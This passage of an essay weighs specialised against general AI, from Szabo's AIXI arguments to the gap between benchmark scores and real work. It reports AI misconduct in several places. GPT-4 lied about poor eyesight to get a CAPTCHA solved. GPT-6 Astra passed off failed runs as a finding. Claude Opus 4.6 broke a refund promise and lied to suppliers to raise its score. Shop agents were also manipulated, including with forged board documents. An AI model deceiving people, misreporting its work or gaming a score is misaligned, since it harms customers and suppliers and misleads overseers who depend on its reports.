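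For the same reason, Szabo did not expect runaway self-improvement. A program that evolves its own code would have to score each new version by how well it will perform later, and the only way to find that out is to run it. He expected gradual improvements instead, "much greater in simulable arenas and much smaller in others".

Finally, he argued that all rapid growth flattens into an S-curve, because computers need matter and only a limited amount is within reach. Even if a civilization expanded into space in every direction, its supply of matter could grow only with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. The speed of individual processors had already stopped doubling.

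### The argument from AIXI

In the comments, Szabo added a mathematical argument about AIXI, the ideal general learner that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes. AIXI acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives each program a weight of

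2^(−length in bits).

A 10-bit program gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights.

No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can tell which programs will ever finish. Hutter therefore defined a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and lets each run for at most t steps per cycle. An earlier paper of his, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, gives the basic idea, which is to run all these programs and use the best output. There are about 2^l of them, so each decision takes about

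t × 2^l

steps. A 100-bit program is only as long as a dozen characters of text, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them. A computer that could run a billion billion programs a second would need 40,000 years for one decision. Ten more bits would multiply that by a thousand.

Szabo concluded that a program with some built-in knowledge of its environment can be exponentially faster than a general one, and compared this to the gains Adam Smith saw in specialised labour. He was slightly wrong to say that AIXItl's computation time grows exponentially with the size of the environment. It grows exponentially with the length of the candidate programs, and a short program can sometimes handle a large environment. AIXItl is still unusable, though, because searching through candidate programs of even 100 bits would take too long.

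Hutter agreed that practical systems should have special-purpose methods from the start. He also showed that knowledge doesn't have to be built in. Write K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes an environment μ. The bound on AIXI's total prediction error is proportional to K(μ). If AIXI first receives some information z, the bound drops to roughly

ln 2 × K(μ|z),

where K(μ|z) is the length of the shortest description for someone who already has z. If an environment takes 10,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 500 with the help of a textbook, the textbook lowers the bound by 95%. The learner stays completely general and receives the textbook as ordinary data. The bound ignores computing time, but it shows that specialised knowledge doesn't require a specialised program.

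### Gwern Branwen's replies

Gwern Branwen, a writer known for long essays on statistics and AI, challenged Szabo in the comments. He argued that AIXI would specialise itself, because each observation rules out more of the programs that could be producing its environment. He also argued that it only had to earn more than it cost to run, which he thought was much easier than beating every expert. People use specialised tools very effectively even though they are slow and don't understand how their computers work, and Branwen asked why a general program couldn't do the same.

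Szabo answered that even covering its costs would be astronomically hard for such a slow learner. He also argued that people are collections of specialised techniques, some inborn and others learned from parents, schools and jobs, rather than general intelligences.

This second answer makes his forecast much harder to test. If a person counts as a collection of specialists, so does a single model that can translate, write software and prove theorems, and no achievement could count as a win for general AI. The forecast can be wrong only if specialised software means separate programs, which is how Szabo described it when he wrote about quadrillions of kinds of machine.

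Branwen suggested that a cut-down version of AIXI called AIXI-MC might earn money by breaking CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes an agent that considers a limited family of models, which predict the next observation from the most recent ones, rather than every possible program. It also samples possible futures at random, taking more samples of the promising ones, rather than working through them all. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) argues that this approach largely preserves AIXI's generality. But the agent had learned only small games such as tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man.

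Szabo replied that a program designed for CAPTCHAs would do the job far better, and at first he was right. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery* (2014) that their neural network for reading house numbers could also read the hardest of Google's CAPTCHAs 99.8% of the time. Later, in a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the general-purpose model GPT-4, with some help from researchers, got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. This is roughly what Branwen meant by using tools without understanding them, except that GPT-4 relied on a person instead of a program.

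### Why the worst case need not matter

AIXItl is slow because it has to be ready for every environment that a program of limited length could handle. A real-world learner can do much better if the problems it meets are easier than the worst case.

Branwen later made this argument at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. One of his examples is the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion routes, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Yet researchers have found the best route through 85,900 locations, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the best. Some of their methods exploit patterns in typical maps, and others find a route that is only nearly the best. Branwen lists further ways around such bounds, including faster hardware, randomness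 and changing the problem, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor for robots with poor vision.

One item on Branwen's list, giving up generality to specialise, supports Szabo's forecast. A program that sorts only numbers can be faster than one that sorts anything. Branwen's argument therefore shows that a general learner can escape the exponential bound, but not that it will beat specialised software.

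A related result, the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to rule out general learners. Averaged over all possible problems of sorting things into two groups, every learner gets 50% of the unseen examples right. This is because, whatever the learner has already seen, half of the possible answer keys put any given unseen example in one group and half put it in the other.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems are nothing like a random sample of all possible problems. Almost all random data cannot be compressed. The chance that some program can shorten a random string by k bits is at most 2^(1−k), so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. Real data has patterns, so it compresses well. The team rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed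 for photographs. The images looked nothing like photographs, but the networks still favored the correct labels over random ones. Neural networks seem to favor simple patterns in general, which is useful in many fields because simple patterns are common in all of them.

### Specialists and generalists since 2025

Szabo's view still has prominent supporters, including Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues argue that a system with limited capacity does better when it concentrates on one task, and that training on several tasks can make it worse at each of them, an effect called negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. They think it very unlikely that one system built both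 to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either job.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected to LeCun's view that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to The Decoder, he conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that brains and today's large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and people can manage only a tiny part of what is computable.

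Goldfeder and colleagues are right about that, but a company choosing software doesn't need it to handle every computable task. They also observe that many large models send different inputs to different parts of the network, and count this as specialisation. But customers still buy one model, whereas Szabo predicted they would buy separate ones. The team's proposed goal, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, is also close to what many others mean by general intelligence.

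Mathematics allows a fairly direct comparison between specialised and general AI. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. That was one point short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days. On the 2025 Olympiad, two general-purpose models, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental model from OpenAI, each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked from the problems in ordinary English and within the students' time limit. Google had given Gemini some extra preparation for such problems, so this wasn't a pure test of generality.

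General-purpose models have since gone far beyond school competitions. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from an easier setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community as having "full confidence" in the proof.

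In cryptography, Szabo predicted that specialised malware would break security long before anything like general AI could. But Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. Anthropic explains in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that the model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, which cost about $100,000, and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength would take 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

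Specialised software still leads in other fields. Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts only weather. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) found that by early September the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. A chatbot asked about a hurricane would do best to look up a forecast from such a model.

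### The cost of building a specialist

Szabo compared how well specialised and general programs do a task, but left out what it costs to build the specialist. Suppose a specialised tool costs F to build and s per use, while a general-purpose model costs g per use and already exists. For n uses, the specialised tool is cheaper if

n(g − s) > F.

If the specialised tool costs $50,000 to build and a tenth of a cent per use, and the general model costs 10 cents per use, the tool becomes cheaper after about 505,000 uses. For a task done 1,000 times, the general model costs $100 and the tool costs more than $50,000.

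Specialised software wins when a task is common and well defined. Arithmetic is an extreme case, since a processor can multiply two numbers in about a billionth of a second, while a large language model performs billions of operations to produce a single word. Specialised software also wins when customers will pay a lot for extra accuracy, as governments do for hurricane forecasts. But offices are full of small jobs that nobody would pay a programmer to automate, and general-purpose models can do many of them. These models haven't lost in the marketplace, since businesses and consumers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on them.

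Szabo's forecast leaves out the size of the market, which limits the division of labor. Adam Smith devoted a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* to this point. A village doesn't buy enough nails to keep a full-time nail maker in business, and for many office tasks there is too little demand to justify a dedicated program.

Szabo's forecast may still prove closer to the truth, because general-purpose models now write software. If a model can build the tool in the example for $500, the tool pays for itself after about 5,000 uses. Specialised programs could then spread through the economy, as he predicted, but general-purpose models would write them.

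### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Szabo's claim about simulation has held up better. Both the Riemann proof and the HAWK attack came from fields where a computer can check at least part of the work. Lean can check each step of a proof, and a cryptographer can test an attack on a small key.

AI companies use such checks in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described an early example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave mathematics and programming problems to a model already trained on a large amount of text. A simple program compared the model's final answer with the correct one, or ran its code on test cases, and rewarded success. On a difficult American mathematics exam, the share of problems the model solved on the first try rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers avoided using a second neural network as the judge in this experiment because the model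 might learn to fool it.

This is a broader method than the one Szabo had in mind, because Lean checks whether a step is correct without simulating anything. Existing records can also supply the answers. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured, and the hurricane model learned from decades of past weather. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence for Szabo's view of specialisation and against his view that learning requires a simulator.

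Gains in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics, can spread to other fields, but this depends on the training method. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics showed little of that improvement in other fields. The team then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. The copies that learned by trial and reward improved in other fields too, while those that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general skills. The study did not cover most of the work people do in offices.

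Another experiment suggests that the reward training adds less than it seems to. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems. The training had mostly made the models better at picking methods they could already use. Liu and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *ProRL*, reporting that much longer training led a model to solve problems the original never solved. In both studies, the models had first learned from text.

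### Self-improvement and S-curves

Szabo was right that nobody can know exactly how a program will behave without running it, but an engineer who wants to improve a program needs only a decent estimate, which small experiments can often provide. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, though it could not forecast every ability this way.

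Researchers have also made progress with the kind of self-improvement that Szabo called useless. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm like those he had worked with, except that its changes to the code are proposed by Gemini rather than made at random. Novikov and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the model it relies on, by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. This is far from runaway self-improvement, and AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score the results, as Szabo would have expected. Whether such gains could compound into explosive progress is a question for models of self-improvement, which need a separate discussion.

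Szabo is right about S-curves, but his point is little help in predicting when growth will level off. Branwen cited the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A current AI chip performs about 10¹⁵, which leaves room for more than a hundred doublings. Nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to Lloyd's limit, so practical obstacles will probably matter much sooner.

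Tim May, who had worked at Intel, raised one of these obstacles in the comments. A chip factory cost less than $20 million around 1970 and more than $5 billion by 2011. May expected the cost to reach $20 billion and doubted that buyers of game consoles and home computers would cover it. He was right about the cost. In 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced that it would spend more than $65 billion on three factories in Arizona. But AI companies, which May had not mentioned as buyers, became major customers.

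### The route he dismissed

Szabo's biggest mistake was about how much computers could learn from text. He wrote that people could feed a computer vast stores of knowledge such as Wikipedia, but that almost all of it would be "nearly meaningless" to the machine. He compared the computer to Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, if she had also lacked most of her sense of touch.

Language models avoid this problem because the text they train on supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to explain what it means or build a simulator. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual one more likely. Knowing some chemistry helps it predict the last line of a chemistry exercise. The people who wrote the text had already done the experiments and made the mistakes, so the model can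 learn from the results without repeating them.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed how general a language model could be. Its model, GPT-3, was trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do a little arithmetic, although nobody had trained it separately for any of these tasks. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right, which made it less accurate at arithmetic than a pocket calculator, though it could do tasks that a calculator can't.

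Chatbots improved just as much at conversation. Szabo had told a reader that the share of people who could see through a chatbot had probably changed little since ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, despite decades of faster computers. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was human. Participants picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time and GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, 73% of the time.

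Szabo had considered text and judged it almost worthless, so this part of his forecast was an ordinary mistake. His AIXI argument, however, is an instance of the small-game fallacy. He wrote that a general AI would have access to the world only "via simulation or sensing", so it would have to discover everything slowly for itself. Including reading changes that conclusion, because a general learner that starts with a library doesn't have to begin from nothing. Leaving out the cost of building specialised programs was another instance of the fallacy, because including it reverses the result for many tasks.

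The last commenter on the essay asked whether Google DeepMind's advances had changed Szabo's mind, and he didn't answer there. His 2012 essay *Pascal's scams* is about unlikely catastrophes, not about competition between specialised and general programs.

Branwen describes the general form of this mistake in *Technology Forecasting*, which has the subtitle "The Garden of Forking Paths". A critic often shows that one way of building something won't work and concludes that nobody will build it. But a technology needs only one way to succeed, and it fails only if every way fails. If there are k independent routes and each has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is

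1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a technology has ten possible routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. A critic who examined any one route would correctly predict that it would fail, but would probably be wrong to conclude that the technology would fail. Szabo knew evolutionary algorithms well and was right that they wouldn't lead to general AI by themselves.

The formula is easy to abuse, because an optimist can always imagine more routes. Routes are also rarely independent. If all ten need the same missing material, the chance of success may be no better than 10%. Branwen accepts two kinds of argument that a technology won't work: a law of physics or information theory that rules out every route, and a difficult step that no route can avoid. One of Szabo's arguments comes close to the first kind. He pointed out that if certain mathematical functions are truly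 hard to reverse, no program, however intelligent, can break a code based on them. HAWK's designers had hoped their scheme was secure in this way, but the attack showed its keys were much weaker than they had thought.

Extra routes also help much more with some goals than with others. Alpöge and Claude had to find a proof only once, and their failed attempts did no harm. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a different result about prime numbers while trying. Scientific American wrote at the time that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved", and the proof came about three months later. A robotaxi has to succeed on every trip, so its engineers can't just keep trying until something works once.

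## AI test scores and real work

In late 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling at the time.

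The ten years have now passed. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

Hinton was extrapolating from tests of image recognition. Researchers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is a small game, and a good score shows that an AI can do those tasks under those rules. Anyone who concludes from that score that the AI can do a whole job commits the small-game fallacy if the job also includes something the AI can't do.

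### Reading scans and being a radiologist

A typical test of AI against radiologists is narrow. In 2017, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford trained a neural network on about 112,000 public chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases. They compared it with four radiologists at spotting pneumonia in 420 X-rays. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. But neither the network nor the radiologists could see the patient's medical history or earlier scans, which a radiologist in a hospital would normally check.

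In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from some hospitals, then tested them on X-rays from others. The networks did significantly worse at the new hospitals in three of five comparisons. They could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99% of the time. Since pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, a network could raise its score by recognizing the hospital.

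Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with surgeons, take tissue samples and teach. Suppose that reading scans takes up a share w of their working time and AI makes it instant. Each radiologist could then handle at most

1/(1 − w)

times as many patients. If w is 40%, that is 1.67 times as many. A hospital that did no more scans than before could manage with 40% fewer radiologists, but one that did two-thirds more scans would need just as many. Faster and cheaper readings give doctors a reason to order more scans.

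By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The American College of Radiology still expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. An aging population needs more scans anyway, so this growth isn't evidence that AI increased demand for radiologists.

In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as now saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

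Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice about training radiologists, and the advice was worse. If Hinton meant only that AI would soon read images better than people, he made the ordinary mistake of picking too early a date. But whether to train radiologists depends on how many radiologists hospitals will need, which also depends on the rest of the job and the number of scans. Hinton committed the small-game fallacy by leaving those out. A student who ignored him and entered an American medical school in 2016 would have finished training around 2025, when radiologists were in demand and very well paid.

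### Programmers who expected to be faster

Software is better for studying the gap between test scores and real work, because researchers can run experiments on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved 62% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark uses automated tests to grade each solution.

From February to June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested tools of this kind on real work. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

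The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, although afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to take 46 minutes with it, took 71, and thought they had taken 48.

The benchmark did not include the people who would use the tool. These developers already knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help. Their projects also had high standards for style and documentation, which automated tests don't check. They accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions but still spent time reading the rest.

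People who cited the trial as proof that AI slows programmers down made a mistake similar to the one they were criticizing. The trial covered one kind of developer and the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Neither result rules out zero effect, since the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

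METR doesn't trust these numbers, because the developers had started avoiding the half of the experiment in which they couldn't use AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of his no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which added to the problem.

Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 18 of 65 hours, or 28%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero. Because of such omissions, METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but it can't say by how much.

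### More code, but few more programs

Even an accurate measure of speed on single tasks would not show how much more a company or an industry produces. Two 2026 studies looked at that directly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so the results are closer to a best case than a typical one.

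The company's output doubled in the tenth month. Its developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, while allowing for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew further with use. By April 2026, the total gain was about 50%. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at the same time, and may or may not have come from AI. Some of the other statistical methods the researchers tried gave smaller effects.

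Developers don't seem to have inflated this count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The estimated gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects.

The tools were also fairly cheap. The average developer used $856 worth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in April 2026. That is about $37 for each extra pull request if AI caused the whole increase, or about $61 if it caused only the 1.5-fold part.

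Neither figure includes the time colleagues spent checking the extra code. The number of pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many to check. The company turned to automated reviewers, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person commented fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes afterward, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues had no data on defects or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

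Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further along to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and compared each one with a similar developer a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

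| What they counted | Output with AI, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

They also looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. A growing share of the new apps had hardly any users. The data can't show whether the extra apps weren't very good or people hadn't discovered them yet.

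Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the steps that people still do, such as reviewing and releasing. They estimate that AI's output and human effort substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. Write X for the amount of code and H for the human work that turns it into a product, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight. Output is then

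(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. More code than that makes practically no difference unless people also review and release faster. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are.

Their data mostly come from public projects and leave out software that companies write for their own use. If a company wrote a small program to automate a tedious spreadsheet, the gain would not appear in app store data.

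### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Both of those studies measured people working with AI. Benchmarks usually test AI working alone, so a fairer comparison is to have AI do someone's job by itself. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried this with three tasks from his own work, and the AI failed all of them.

Epoch then built a larger test. It gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders scored the results against Epoch's requirements for its own employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

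In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They point out that this isn't 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and because Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

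In one especially bad failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A benchmark with a known correct answer would have marked this wrong, but in research nobody has the answer beforehand, so somebody has to notice that the result looks odd.

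The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models. None met the employee standard, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor graders.

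Epoch also combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, and its rankings don't match the scores on its own work.

| Model | Position on Epoch's benchmark index | Score on Epoch's own work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tied for first in October | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Slightly behind, with 166 points | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 points in November, then a record | 82% |
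| GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

The index's November record comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The index did not help predict the 17-point difference between the two newest models. However, eleven tasks from one small organization is a small sample, and another employer might well rank the two models in the opposite order.

### A simulated shop and a real one

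Shopkeeping allows a closer comparison, because the startup Andon Labs built both a simulated version and a real one. In February 2025, it published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine. The AI starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location, looks for products, emails suppliers and sets prices. A formula determines how much the simulated customers buy, based on price, weather, season and day of the week.

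Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for a person who made one attempt. Its results varied a lot. In one run it decided to close the business, mistook the continuing $2 fee for fraud and tried to report it to the FBI.

Soon afterward, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called this Project Vend. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

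The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged the AI and talked it into giving them discount codes and sometimes free goods. One of them asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in, so the AI stocked up on metal cubes and sold them at a loss. The AI also made mistakes that customers hadn't talked it into. It told people to pay into an account that didn't exist, and when somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

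Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had switched to newer models, given the shop better tools, and opened branches in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring the AI to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. A second AI, appointed as chief executive to supervise the first, was less useful because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

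In late 2025, Anthropic put a version of the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Journalists persuaded the AI running it to give everything away and to order a PlayStation, and the shop lost more than $1,000. Its owners then added an AI chief executive. A journalist produced forged documents that appeared to show the board suspending the chief executive's powers, and prices dropped to zero again.

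Simulated customers couldn't do any of this because they could only choose whether to buy. Real customers could also gain from things outside the shop. A journalist, for example, gets a much better story if the shop goes bankrupt than if it sells crisps at a fair price. The bet against the currency in Szabo's objection to blockchain designs is the same kind of outside stake.

Andon Labs made its simulation harder in November 2025. In Vending-Bench 2, suppliers can go out of business or try to overcharge, and dissatisfied customers ask for refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at first, finishing its simulated year with about $5,500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, though Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make around $63,000.

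Opus 4.6 earned some of its money by cheating. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and it lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged. This was profitable in the simulation because the score counts only the money at the end of the year. In a real shop, the customer could complain to her colleagues or her bank. A high score may therefore come partly from behavior that would ruin a real business. Szabo made the same point about people who play one-round games for a few dollars.

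### How quickly the gap is closing

People who take benchmarks seriously can fairly reply to most of this that the gaps were measured at particular times, and that AI has improved very quickly since some of them were measured.

The best evidence for this is the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects (about six) when the index came out and 15.8% (about 38) about eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The leading score on Epoch's own test also rose, from 65% in October to 82% in November.

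Benchmark makers are also choosing harder and more realistic tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark covering valuable fields such as chip design, finance and law, on which the best model scored 12% in November 2026. A low score like this is weak evidence of how useful AI is, because benchmark makers usually choose tasks that current models can't do yet so that the benchmark can measure progress.

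Most jobs still have no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 29 benchmarks and finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations include a task with at least five test questions. Among healthcare practitioners, Hinton's example, only 12 of 89 occupations do. Mercor sells AI evaluations, so it has an interest in pointing out the gaps, but the count is plausible.

Companies can also change the job to suit the tool. When human reviewers fell behind at the company that He and colleagues studied, it turned to automated reviewers, which within months were covering more pull requests than people were. Managers who had written little code began writing more. Anthropic has gone further. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six hours for every hour of human work. The share of junior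 people among the company's technical hires had by then fallen from 27% to 9%. But during a typical interactive session, the agent spent 80% of the time idle, waiting for a person to answer, so the human bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe evidently exists at an AI company too.

A sceptic who treats the current gap as permanent leaves out both of these changes, which could easily reverse the conclusion. An optimist who extrapolates from test scores still has to explain who will check the work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is enthusiastic without making this mistake. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but says this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

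### What a score supports

A test score is good evidence of how well an AI will do similar tasks at work, if the grading is as strict as it would be there. Sometimes the test and the work are the same, as when an AI writes a proof and the proof checker Lean verifies it.

For most work, the value of a score depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the AI's version is acceptable with probability p, and it takes c hours to give the AI its instructions and check the result. If the person has to start again whenever the AI fails, the expected time is

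c + (1 − p)T.
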